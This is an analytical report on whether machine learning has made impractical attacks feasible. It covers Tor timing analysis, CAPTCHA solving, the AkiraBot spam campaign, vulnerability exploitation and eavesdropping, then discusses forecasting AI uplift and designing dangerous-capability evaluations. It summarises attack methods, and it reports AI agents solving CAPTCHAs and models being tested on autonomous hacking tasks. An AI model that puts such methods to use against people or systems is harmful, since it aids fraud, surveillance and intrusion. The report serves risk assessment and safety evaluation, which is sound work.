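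Researchers have since broken the protection of commercial chips, and Picek's examples include Google's Titan security key. These were demonstrations, though, not recorded use.

### Timing analysis against Tor users

Between 2019 and 2021, German police investigating the child-abuse site Boystown identified people who were using Tor. The broadcaster NDR, quoted by Security Affairs, saw documents showing four successes in one investigation. The police used timing analysis, which matches the timing of data packets at one point in the network with their timing at another. The more relays an agency watches, the more likely a suspect's connection is to pass through one of them.

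marx.wtf's *Law enforcement undermines Tor* (2024), whose author reviewed some of the documents, describes what came next. Once investigators knew which relay a suspect used to enter Tor, a court ordered the internet provider Telefónica to report every customer who connected to it. The order allowed up to three months, but the police had what they needed after a few days.

Unlike website fingerprinting, which observes only the user's end of a connection, timing analysis compares measurements from two places, so it can work without a trained model. None of the published accounts mentions one. NDR reported that people had previously considered the attack "practically impossible". It seems to have become feasible because more relays were being watched, since marx.wtf says that the number under surveillance in Germany had risen sharply.

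Accounts differ on how many people the attack threatens. In the Tor Project's *Is Tor still safe to use?*, isabela and pavel (2024) said they believed it had affected one user of an old version of Ricochet, a discontinued chat program. According to marx.wtf, two of the four successes involved Ricochet and the other two involved ordinary onion services, which are sites hosted inside Tor. The attack works best when a service has little traffic. Experts told DW that people who only browse the web with Tor are hardly at risk, but that sources who upload large files to a whistleblowing site may be at risk.

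American court records suggest that attacks on Tor itself are rare. Tippe and Tippe (2024), in *Onion Services in the Wild*, examined 136 criminal cases involving onion services to find the lead that identified each defendant. The lead came from physical surveillance in 20% of cases, malware in 14% and accomplices in 10%. It came from an attack on Tor's protocol in three cases (2.2%), all of which went back to a single operation in 2014. Relays run for research at Carnegie Mellon University had altered parts of Tor's messages to link traffic to users, and the FBI obtained the records. Website fingerprinting is not among the methods in the study.

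### How CAPTCHA solving became routine

In 2010 US prosecutors charged four men with using "CAPTCHA Bots" to buy more than 1.5 million event tickets, which they allegedly resold for a profit of over $25 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010), the bots answered image and audio puzzles faster than any person could. But E-Commerce Times reports that the indictment described a database of the puzzle images, which were limited in number, and their answers. The bots therefore seem to have looked up at least some of the answers, which requires no machine learning.

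Other attackers paid people to solve the puzzles. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined five solving services, of which four advertised human workers and one, CapSolver, advertised only AI. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven services now charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles. By 2021, machine learning could compete with this very cheap labour. The program described in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) did better than two human services and slightly worse than three, and was more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest of them.

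Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, report these success rates, the last of them from their own test:

| Year | Solver | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Neural network for recognising images | Google's reCAPTCHA image puzzles | 70.8% |
| 2025 | Agent using GPT-4o | 26 kinds of CAPTCHA | 60.7% |
| 2026 | Free models on an ordinary laptop | 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions | 92.6% |

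The figures do not form a trend because the tests differ. The 2025 agent faced a much wider range of puzzles, and the 2026 figure is per session, in which a solver may get several puzzles. On single puzzles, the free models scored only 58% on one type and 43.5% on the other. At 58%, a solver would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 93% of the time, so a solver that often fails single puzzles can still be good enough.

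Cost has changed more clearly than accuracy. The GPT-4o agent cost $24 per thousand puzzles, which is more than the services charge, while Sivakorn and Gottlieb's models cost nothing per puzzle and needed no training. General-purpose models still often fail on some kinds of puzzle. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark that includes web pages with distracting content, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle of five kinds but only 22% to 64% of the puzzles of the other five kinds.

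SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* describes a spam program that promoted a dubious marketing service through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. The program had targeted more than 420,000 sites since September 2024 and successfully spammed at least 80,000. An OpenAI model wrote a different message for each site, which probably helped the spam get past filters. When disguising itself as an ordinary visitor was not enough, the program used CAPTCHA-solving services, including CapSolver. These services probably used machine learning, but the records do not show how many of the 80,000 successes depended on them.

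Solving services also help criminals break into accounts. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk, in which 65% of attacks used solving services and connections routed through home internet addresses.

Websites have responded by relying less on puzzles. Ousat and colleagues found that the services almost always solved puzzle-based CAPTCHAs but succeeded 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3. That version usually shows no puzzle and instead scores visitors on background signals. It made up two-thirds of the CAPTCHA systems they detected on popular sites. Agents controlling a browser could still pass it if the browser session appeared trustworthy enough.

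CAPTCHA solving has the strongest record of real use, but it is a weak example of machine learning making an impractical attack feasible, because attackers could already afford to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. It also suits criminals unusually well, because they can work remotely, learn at once whether an attempt has succeeded, and lose almost nothing when one fails.

### Cheaper ways in

Ousat and colleagues describe most malicious actors as choosing whichever method takes the least money and effort. Someone who wants a password can buy a stolen one or send a phishing message that tricks the victim into revealing it. Recovering a password from the sound of typing requires a microphone near each victim and works worst on random passwords. According to Verizon's 2025 breach report, which Ousat and colleagues cite, attackers got in with stolen credentials in 22% of confirmed breaches.

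Technical attacks sometimes take the least effort, because an attacker can often reuse one exploit against every organisation that has not fixed the flaw. According to Tenable's (2026) summary of Verizon's 2026 report, software flaws were the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, and the median time to fix one had risen from 32 to 43 days.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws available to them. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the number recorded in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. These figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were recorded in those six months. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* gives 48,196 for all of 2025.

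A smaller share of a larger total can still mean more attacks. The 495 newly exploited flaws in six months were somewhat more than half of the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in all of 2025. The share also overstates how many of a year's new flaws are exploited that year, because it includes older flaws that attackers have just begun to exploit. About 1% of the flaws recorded in 2025, or roughly 480, had been exploited by the end of that year.

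Public exploit code existed for more than 10,000 of the 2025 flaws, about one in five. VulnCheck found that much of the AI-generated code did not work or was fake. But the gap between one in five and the one in 100 known to be exploited is wide enough to suggest that attackers also ignored many flaws that had working code.

Attackers have exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate as other flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI, but only 126 had become published records, and attackers had exploited one.

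These figures cover flaws that somebody reported, usually so that the software's makers could fix them. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has a strong reason to keep it secret. The figures show that attacks do not increase in proportion to the number of known flaws, but they provide little evidence of how much AI helps attackers find unreported ones.

### Attacks that leave no trace

Victims may not notice eavesdropping as they would spam or a break-in. Picek defines side-channel attacks as passive, meaning that the device works normally while the attacker reads its signals, so the victim may have nothing to discover. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carving containing a hidden microphone. It hung in his residence until 1952, when American officials found the device, according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense. That microphone picked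 up speech, but one recording the sound of typing would be no easier to notice.

Official records have gaps too. Tippe and Tippe had to leave out 48 of the 184 court cases they found for lack of usable information, often because documents were sealed or redacted. They also could not rule out parallel construction, in which investigators hide how they found a suspect by showing the court another way to obtain the same evidence. According to a US court filing quoted by marx.wtf, prosecutors claimed to know only that the defendant's internet address came from a British tip, not how anyone had uncovered it. The German timing analyses became public about three years after the investigation.

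How much a missing record proves depends on how often the attack would have been used. If each use has a probability d of becoming public, and uses come to light independently, the probability that n uses leave no public record is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

Suppose that d, the chance that any one use becomes public, is 1%. Ten uses would then all remain secret about 90% of the time, so the lack of a record is almost no evidence that they didn't happen. The chance that a thousand uses would all remain secret is about 1 in 23,000. These figures assume that each use becomes public independently of the others. One agency's secrecy can hide all of its operations together, so the chance that many uses remain secret could be higher.

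Criminals are also more likely than intelligence agencies to be discovered. They usually have to act on what they learn, by taking money, entering accounts or selling their tools, and investigators can trace those actions back to the attack. SentinelLABS reconstructed the AkiraBot campaign largely from the spammer's own files. An agency can read another government's messages for years without doing anything that reveals its source.

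The lack of recorded cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals are not using machine-learning eavesdropping on a large scale, but it is poor evidence about intelligence agencies. Agencies have used sound and emissions to eavesdrop in the past, so it is plausible that they have adopted the newer methods, though nothing public confirms it.

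## What the record implies for forecasting AI uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the tools already available. Past attacks give some guide to where it might appear:

| Attack | First published | Main obstacle | Result with machine learning | Most realistic test | Recorded use with machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering typing from sound | 2004 | Labelled recordings of the victim's keyboard | Unnecessary for English prose since 2005 | Real internet calls from quiet rooms, 2026 | None public |
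| Reading screens from radio emissions | 1985; digital screens 2004 | Digital encoding scrambles the picture | Wrong characters cut from 92% to 30%, 2024 | Hallway test at up to 20 metres, 2025 | None public |
| Extracting keys from chips | 1999 | Countermeasures, and expert work on each target | Keys recovered from three masked signature designs, 2023 | A second chip on the same type of test board | None public |
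| Recognising web pages in Tor traffic | By 2011 | Features chosen by hand, and false alarms | 98% accuracy in a closed world, 2018 | 96% precision at a 9% base rate, with staged visits, 2026 | None public |
| Naming pseudonymous writers | 2008, from film ratings | Investigators' time | 45% of people matched at 99% precision, 2026 | Web search named 226 of 338 people correctly, 2026 | None in the studies |
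| Adapting processor attacks | 2006 and 2018 | Expert work on each target | 60% to 100% of guided runs succeeded, 2026 | Three real processors owned by the researchers | None in the studies |
| Solving CAPTCHAs | In use by 2010 | Cost of paying people | 71% of image puzzles, 2016 | 93% of 500 live sessions, 2026 | Routine |

The delay between an attack's first publication and the machine-learning result ranges from one year for keyboards to 24 for chips, so it is useless as a rule of thumb. An average would also mislead, because it would leave out attacks that nobody has improved yet. The arrival of new tools seems to matter more than an attack's age. Researchers applied deep learning to attacks on chips in 2016, Tor traffic in 2017 and screens by 2019. The results on pseudonymous writers and processor attacks both came in 2026, once language models could do the work.

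Human work was at least part of the obstacle in five of the seven cases (all except keyboards and screens), and machine learning took over much of that work each time. It helped less with false alarms, which still limit attacks on Tor traffic. It never gave attackers in these cases access they had lacked, such as a microphone in the victim's room or an antenna beside the chip.

### The missing failures

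The table is not evidence that machine learning usually makes impractical attacks feasible, because people noticed these cases only after they succeeded. A group that spends a year training networks on some other signal without success may publish nothing, and no journalist will write about it. Some failures are known, such as those of neural networks against full-strength ciphers, because ciphers are important enough that even a failure is worth publishing.

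Suppose that five of the cases count as successes. The success rate then depends on how many comparable attacks there were:

| Comparable attacks | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 3% to 22% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 1% to 6% |

Nobody has counted the comparable attacks, so the record fits every row equally well. A count alone would still leave a lot of uncertainty, as the confidence intervals show.

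The bias can be large even when some failures come to light. If s is the true success rate, a the chance that people hear of a success, and b the chance that they hear of a failure, then

share of successes among known cases = s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

As an invented example, if 5% of attempts succeeded, and 90% of successes but only 5% of failures became known, about 49% of the known cases would be successes, nearly ten times the true rate.

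A fair sample should include attacks regardless of what happened to them later. Researchers could take every attack paper from a few security conferences over ten years and keep those for which somebody named an obstacle at the time. They would define success in advance, then search for machine-learning versions of each attack. Attacks that nobody had tried to improve would need a separate category. Counting them as failures would understate what machine learning can do, while leaving them out would probably overstate it, since researchers tend to try the most promising targets.

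Such a study would also need to include unpublished failures. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results have asked AI companies to disclose theirs, but academic groups have unpublished failures too.

### When an attack pays

A forecast can also start from attackers' costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of an attacker who wants money:

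value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack.

The attack is profitable when it earns more from all its victims than it costs to find a flaw and develop a way to use it. This explains why criminals have mostly attacked popular software. An application with 10,000 users may be easier to attack than one with 10 million, but it is not a thousand times easier, so attacking it is seldom profitable.

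Suppose a hypothetical attack earns $5 from each of 4,000 victims, or $20,000 in all. If a specialist charges $30,000 to prepare it, the attacker loses $10,000. If AI lowers the preparation cost to $3,000 and nothing else changes, the attacker gains $17,000, and the number of victims needed to break even falls from 6,000 to 600.

If somebody also has to visit each victim, at a cost of $50, the attacker loses $45 on every victim, and even free preparation would not make the attack profitable. A criminal who wants to record the sound of typing but has no microphone near the victims is in roughly this position.

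Carlini and colleagues also measured the cost of using a language model to look for flaws in 200 browser extensions. The extensions each had fewer than 1,000 users, and few people had any reason to examine them. The model's output listed 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were genuine and three were serious. The model's fees came to $270, or $90 per serious flaw. Those three flaws could have exposed at most 3,000 people, so an attacker would have needed at least nine cents from each to recover the fees.

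That leaves out the labour of checking all 54 reports, which the researchers did themselves because the models of the time could not. They considered such attacks too expensive then, but expected falling prices to change that. In another of their tests, a newer model was more accurate than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, who loses only 10% of the value if 10% of attempts fail. This is true when a failed attempt wastes almost no time or money. The argument applies well to CAPTCHAs, but not to a search in which somebody has to check the reports and nearly two-thirds of them are wrong.

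Preparing an attack may also remain expensive after one part of the work becomes cheap. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that finding a flaw is only part of building a working attack on well-protected software. Such an attack often has to combine several flaws and get past other defences, and brokers pay millions of dollars for the best ones. The paper argues that making flaws cheaper to find does not bring the price of these attacks down to the cost of running a model.

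The economic model covers only attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues leave out governments, which they say already have the necessary resources. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that high costs steer most criminals away from the best-defended financial systems but do not deter a state that wants to cause disruption and hardly cares what it spends. Even a long history of minor, mostly criminal attacks is therefore poor evidence for forecasting a rare, severe one.

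For the cases in the table, the economic model works best where the obstacle was labour. It explains fairly well why criminals solve CAPTCHAs but apparently do not eavesdrop on keyboards. It is much less useful for predicting what an intelligence agency will do, because another government's messages have no market price.

### Rate-limiting steps

An attack usually has several steps, and making one easier may only move the difficulty to another. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* bases a forecasting method on this point. It defines a rate-limiting step as one that quickly becomes harder as attackers do more of it, for instance because they run out of suitable victims. Speeding up any other step has little effect.

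An invented attack with three steps shows how this works. The figures are the number of attacks a week that each step could support:

| | Choosing targets | Adapting the attack | Collecting the proceeds | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Choosing is ten times faster | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Adapting is ten times faster | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Adapting and collecting are ten times faster | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

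A tenfold improvement in one step does not change the number of attacks, while the same improvement in another step doubles it. Improving two steps tenfold at once increases the number of attacks tenfold.

In *Attack Chain Analyses*, the same institute expects AI to increase attacks significantly only if three conditions hold. The AI must help with every rate-limiting step, the increase must not provoke a strong response such as arrests or better security, and defenders must benefit less than attackers. The institute expects growth in scams that involve a conversation with each victim, because AI can do the repetitive work. It expects little growth in attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, partly because attackers may run out of machines that are easy to hijack.

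These forecasts give the direction of change but not its size. The institute has published its analysis for two of five planned categories of attack, and in *AI and Cybersecurity* it calls the work an early, partial draft. The forecasts' accuracy also depends heavily on judging correctly which steps limit attackers. One member of the institute's expert panel said that state attackers are generally limited by the intelligence they need for an operation, not by technical ability. If so, AI that improves only their technical ability would change little.

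Forecasting uplift by identifying an attack's limiting step fits the record. Machine learning changed little for criminals where a step was already cheap, as with CAPTCHAs, or where another obstacle remained, as with keyboards. However, the limiting step is easy to identify once the outcome is known. A harder test would be to publish a list of limiting steps now and check it against what attackers do over the next few years.

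### Putting numbers on the risk

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempted numerical estimates for nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Their basic calculation is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The group estimated every factor for a world without AI, mainly from published data on past attacks. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from one of two public security tests.

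Nine security experts answered questions about one type of attack, ransomware against small companies. Consulting them was slow and expensive, so for the other eight types the group had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

The results indicated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm for seven of the nine types and reduced it for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, so at least part of the apparent fall comes from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates for a world without AI, which left out some of the rare, very large losses that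 had raised the average.

For ransomware against small companies, the group could compare simulated experts with real ones. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the calculation multiplies these factors, the simulated and human estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' estimates also varied widely, and one expert's estimate with AI was a third of that expert's estimate without it.

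Because the calculation multiplies four factors, the result is about five times too high if each factor is 50% too high. The estimates also assume that defenders do not respond, and neither security test measures the ability to deceive people, which many attacks require. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little about their work, and mostly about their successes, so the estimates without AI have the same selection problem as the case table. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

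The institute's method and Murray and colleagues' calculation can give different answers about the same advance. If an attack has ten steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 2.8% to 10.7%. By the calculation, harm increases nearly fourfold. By the institute's method, harm might change little if attackers were already short of victims. The calculation multiplies the chance of success by the number of attempts, so it reflects a shortage of victims only if the estimated number of attempts does.

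A narrower question, such as whether AI can provide a particular skill, may be easier to answer. A company can test its models for one skill much more easily than it can predict a year's worth of crime. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers self-spreading programs that destroy data, like the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. It identifies one scarce skill as the main bottleneck, and reports a pilot survey that asked security experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI made that skill widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, and the estimates don't cover how likely AI is to provide the skill.

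None of these methods is an accepted standard. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that no widely accepted frameworks exist for evaluating what AI can do in this field or tracking how that changes.

### From classifiers to general models

Most of the older results in the table come from classifiers that each did one job. A network that recognises keystrokes cannot find a victim, place a microphone or decide what to do with a password. A general model can help with many steps, so a record made up mainly of classifiers could understate its effect. But many people who ask a general model for help don't know how to use it as well as a researcher knows how to use a classifier they trained.

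Three randomised trials with human participants bear on forecasts of AI uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial of its kind, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off.

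The models gave no significant benefit. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Participants with models tended to get further through the steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, though the uncertainty range included a small decrease. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

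The result is a reason to be cautious about expert forecasts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would succeed, and both figures were far too high. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasters expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Murray and colleagues' estimates depend on the same kind of judgement about how much AI will help.

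Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests, based on the contrast between the two studies, that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

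The need for laboratory work cannot be the whole explanation, because a trial of computer attacks, which require none, also found little benefit. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, asked 157 people to attempt practice attacks with several stages. AI made no statistically significant difference on most measures of completing a whole attack, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. It helped novices most with the opening questions. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, which probably reduced the benefit.

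The length of a task therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it is physical. AI helped people answer questions and start unfamiliar work, but it helped much less with finishing a long series of steps where failing any one could mean failing the whole task. The classifiers showed a similar gap between scoring high on one step and succeeding in an attack under realistic conditions.

### When several obstacles fall together

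The trials used models that were old by the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial began in June 2025, and Aguirre and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that a one-time test shows only how the models of that time performed. It cites a benchmark of machine-learning competitions on which the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. It also reports that the length of software and research tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents could handle tasks about six times as long in December 2026 as in June 2025.

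Later systems also need less from their users. Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often outperformed novices using them, evidently because the novices did not draw on the models' full abilities. Agents that plan their work and check the results, such as Heelan's exploit-writing agents and those that identify pseudonymous writers, avoid much of this loss in performance and remove several obstacles that a novice with a chatbot would still face.

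This is the strongest reason to doubt that the classifiers' record, or the 2025 trials, will predict what agents can do on a computer. In the three-step example, the number of attacks would have at most doubled until AI helped with both limiting steps.

The argument is weaker for work that a person must do by hand, such as placing an antenna beside a chip or handling living cells. It is also weaker where an agent has no program that can immediately check whether an attempt worked, as in identifying Tor users by eavesdropping or naming a careful pseudonymous writer.

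If the number of attacks stays flat, a lasting barrier may remain, or AI may have removed every obstacle but one. Forecasters can tell these apart only by measuring each step of an attack separately and repeating the measurements as models improve.

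## What the record implies for choosing dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause serious harm. Before they release a model, AI developers already test it separately on some steps of an attack. Nobody can test every model on every attack, so developers must decide which attacks matter most and which parts of them to turn into tasks.

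### How developers set their priorities

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if a model poses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists the threats each framework covers. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

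OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five conditions for tracking a capability closely. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that older tools could not cause at the same scale or cost, and it must be immediate or beyond repair.

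Most of the attacks that machine learning has improved would not meet the severity condition. METR's list of threats does not include eavesdropping or identifying pseudonymous writers, although language models can now identify such writers cheaply.

For each area it tracks, a company sets a threshold for how much a model may help before stronger safeguards apply. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) use different baselines from OpenAI's:

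| Framework | Example of a threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model can replace the scarce experts who are the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |

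If developers compare each model with a fixed baseline instead of with the previous model, they will notice when small improvements add up. But this comparison can also count progress that has nothing to do with AI. The faster Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers, for example, came after 2021 but was apparently developed without machine learning. A model that helped someone repeat it would provide uplift over the tools of 2021, but perhaps little over papers that anyone can now read.

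*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for risks outside their chosen categories. The scores reflect companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do.

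Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions, but their thresholds are still loosely defined. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that thresholds for cyberattacks can be hard to set and evaluate.

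Impractical published attacks are one place to look for risks that the chosen evaluation categories miss. Researchers have already shown that most of each attack works, and they have often named the remaining obstacle.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic way to choose tests. Some stages of an attack, such as finding an unknown flaw, have traditionally taken so much time and skill that only well-funded attackers attempted them. The paper argues that if AI greatly reduces the time and skill these stages take, many more people can carry out the attack, even if the AI does nothing that an expert couldn't. It therefore proposes tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation.

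The work had four steps:

1. The group chose typical attacks. It analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, along with records of past breaches. It selected seven kinds of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, overloading a service, intercepting communications, exploiting unknown flaws, and two ways of attacking websites.

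2. It looked for the costly stages. Each attack has up to seven, from gathering information about the target to stealing or destroying its data. Records of breaches and experts' estimates of cost indicated which stages had held attackers back.

3. It matched tests to those stages. The company Pattern Labs supplied 50 tasks that were not public, which reduced the risk that a model had seen them in training.

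4. It ran a model on the tasks and used the results to estimate where AI might lower an attacker's costs.

In each task, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, using at most 30 commands. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash found 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | 14% |
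| Hard | 1 of 12 | 8% |

The model succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and writing malware (30%), and much less often at gathering information (11%) and exploiting flaws (6%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

The test was too small to show much about hard attacks, since one success in 12 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. The first step is also likely to miss attacks that are still impractical, because it relies on recorded attempts, which show where attackers already try to use AI. The preference for common attacks makes an impractical one even less likely to enter the basket.

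### How far newer models have moved

*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) repeated the reassuring conclusion that April, but it was soon out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash had often got stuck trying small variations of an approach that didn't work. By July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4, evaluated with Pattern Labs, was much better at changing its approach.

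On a hacking exercise used by OpenAI, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that models in 2023 could complete only tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience, but in 2025 began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years.

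Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which should flag that a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a later model that crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in a test using eight challenges from the DeepMind benchmark. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro also crossed that threshold but did not reach the critical level.

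In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI's announcement falls short of showing that Astra can do this, but 16 months earlier the DeepMind group could rule out even much weaker capabilities.

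None of these results comes from running a new model on all 50 DeepMind tasks, so they show rapid progress but don't measure it on a single scale.

### Five criteria for choosing tests

Developers should test whether a model can overcome the obstacle that made an attack impractical before they test the whole attack. The language models that Dipta and colleagues tested usually managed a Prime+Probe attack with specialist guidance, but never without it. A developer who had tested only the whole attack would have recorded a failure without learning that the models lacked only guidance. Developers still need to test the whole attack occasionally, because they can be wrong about what the obstacle is.

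An evaluation score means little unless it is compared with that of the best method that doesn't use AI. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 had a near-perfect score at identifying Netflix subscribers from eight ratings, but classical software did almost as well. Because such software also improves, a developer could report uplift over both today's best alternative and the best one available in a fixed year.

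Evaluators should also vary test conditions, particularly noise, targets and base rates. Robust Fingerprinting, for example, had been among the best attacks on Tor traffic, but when researchers tested it on a connection absent from its training data, it found almost none of the target visits.

Hacking exercises like DeepMind's have a similar weakness. They resemble a closed world because every task contains something to find. Suppose a model detects 80% of exploitable flaws and wrongly reports one in 5% of sound components. If 5 components in 1,000 have such a flaw, the model will find 4 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, for a precision of 7%. False alarms matter much less when an agent can run its exploit and see at once whether it works. A good set of tests would therefore include some targets with no flaw and some where no automatic check can confirm an exploit.

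Success rates can also hide a fall in cost. A test of accuracy alone would have shown no uplift from the cheaper version of Paleka and colleagues' agent, because it only matched professional investigators. Its advantage was that it cost far less. The cost has to include checking:

cost per success = (cost per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

If each attempt costs $3 and 10% succeed, a success costs $30 on average when a program checks the results for free. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $100, a success costs $1,030.

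Finally, developers need to repeat tests when models change. The Tor defence WTF-PAD worked well against early attacks but failed against Deep Fingerprinting. Google DeepMind reassesses a new version if it has gained meaningful capabilities that could undermine the earlier safety judgement. Developers also need to retest when an agent gets new tools, since better software around it can let it do more even when the underlying model stays the same.

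The DeepMind framework already includes all five ideas in some form: tests of bottlenecks, comparisons with people and non-AI tools, tests with noisy data and active defences, measurements of time and reliability, and regular updates. The published results meet fewer of these aims. They give success rates for one model and infer possible savings from them, instead of measuring the resources an attacker would need at each stage with and without AI.

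### Whether old attacks predict the worst harms

The attacks in this record expose secrets, identify people or break into computers, whereas safety frameworks mostly cover events that could kill thousands. The worst future harm might also have no published precedent. If so, a developer who studied old attacks could develop good tests for the wrong capabilities.
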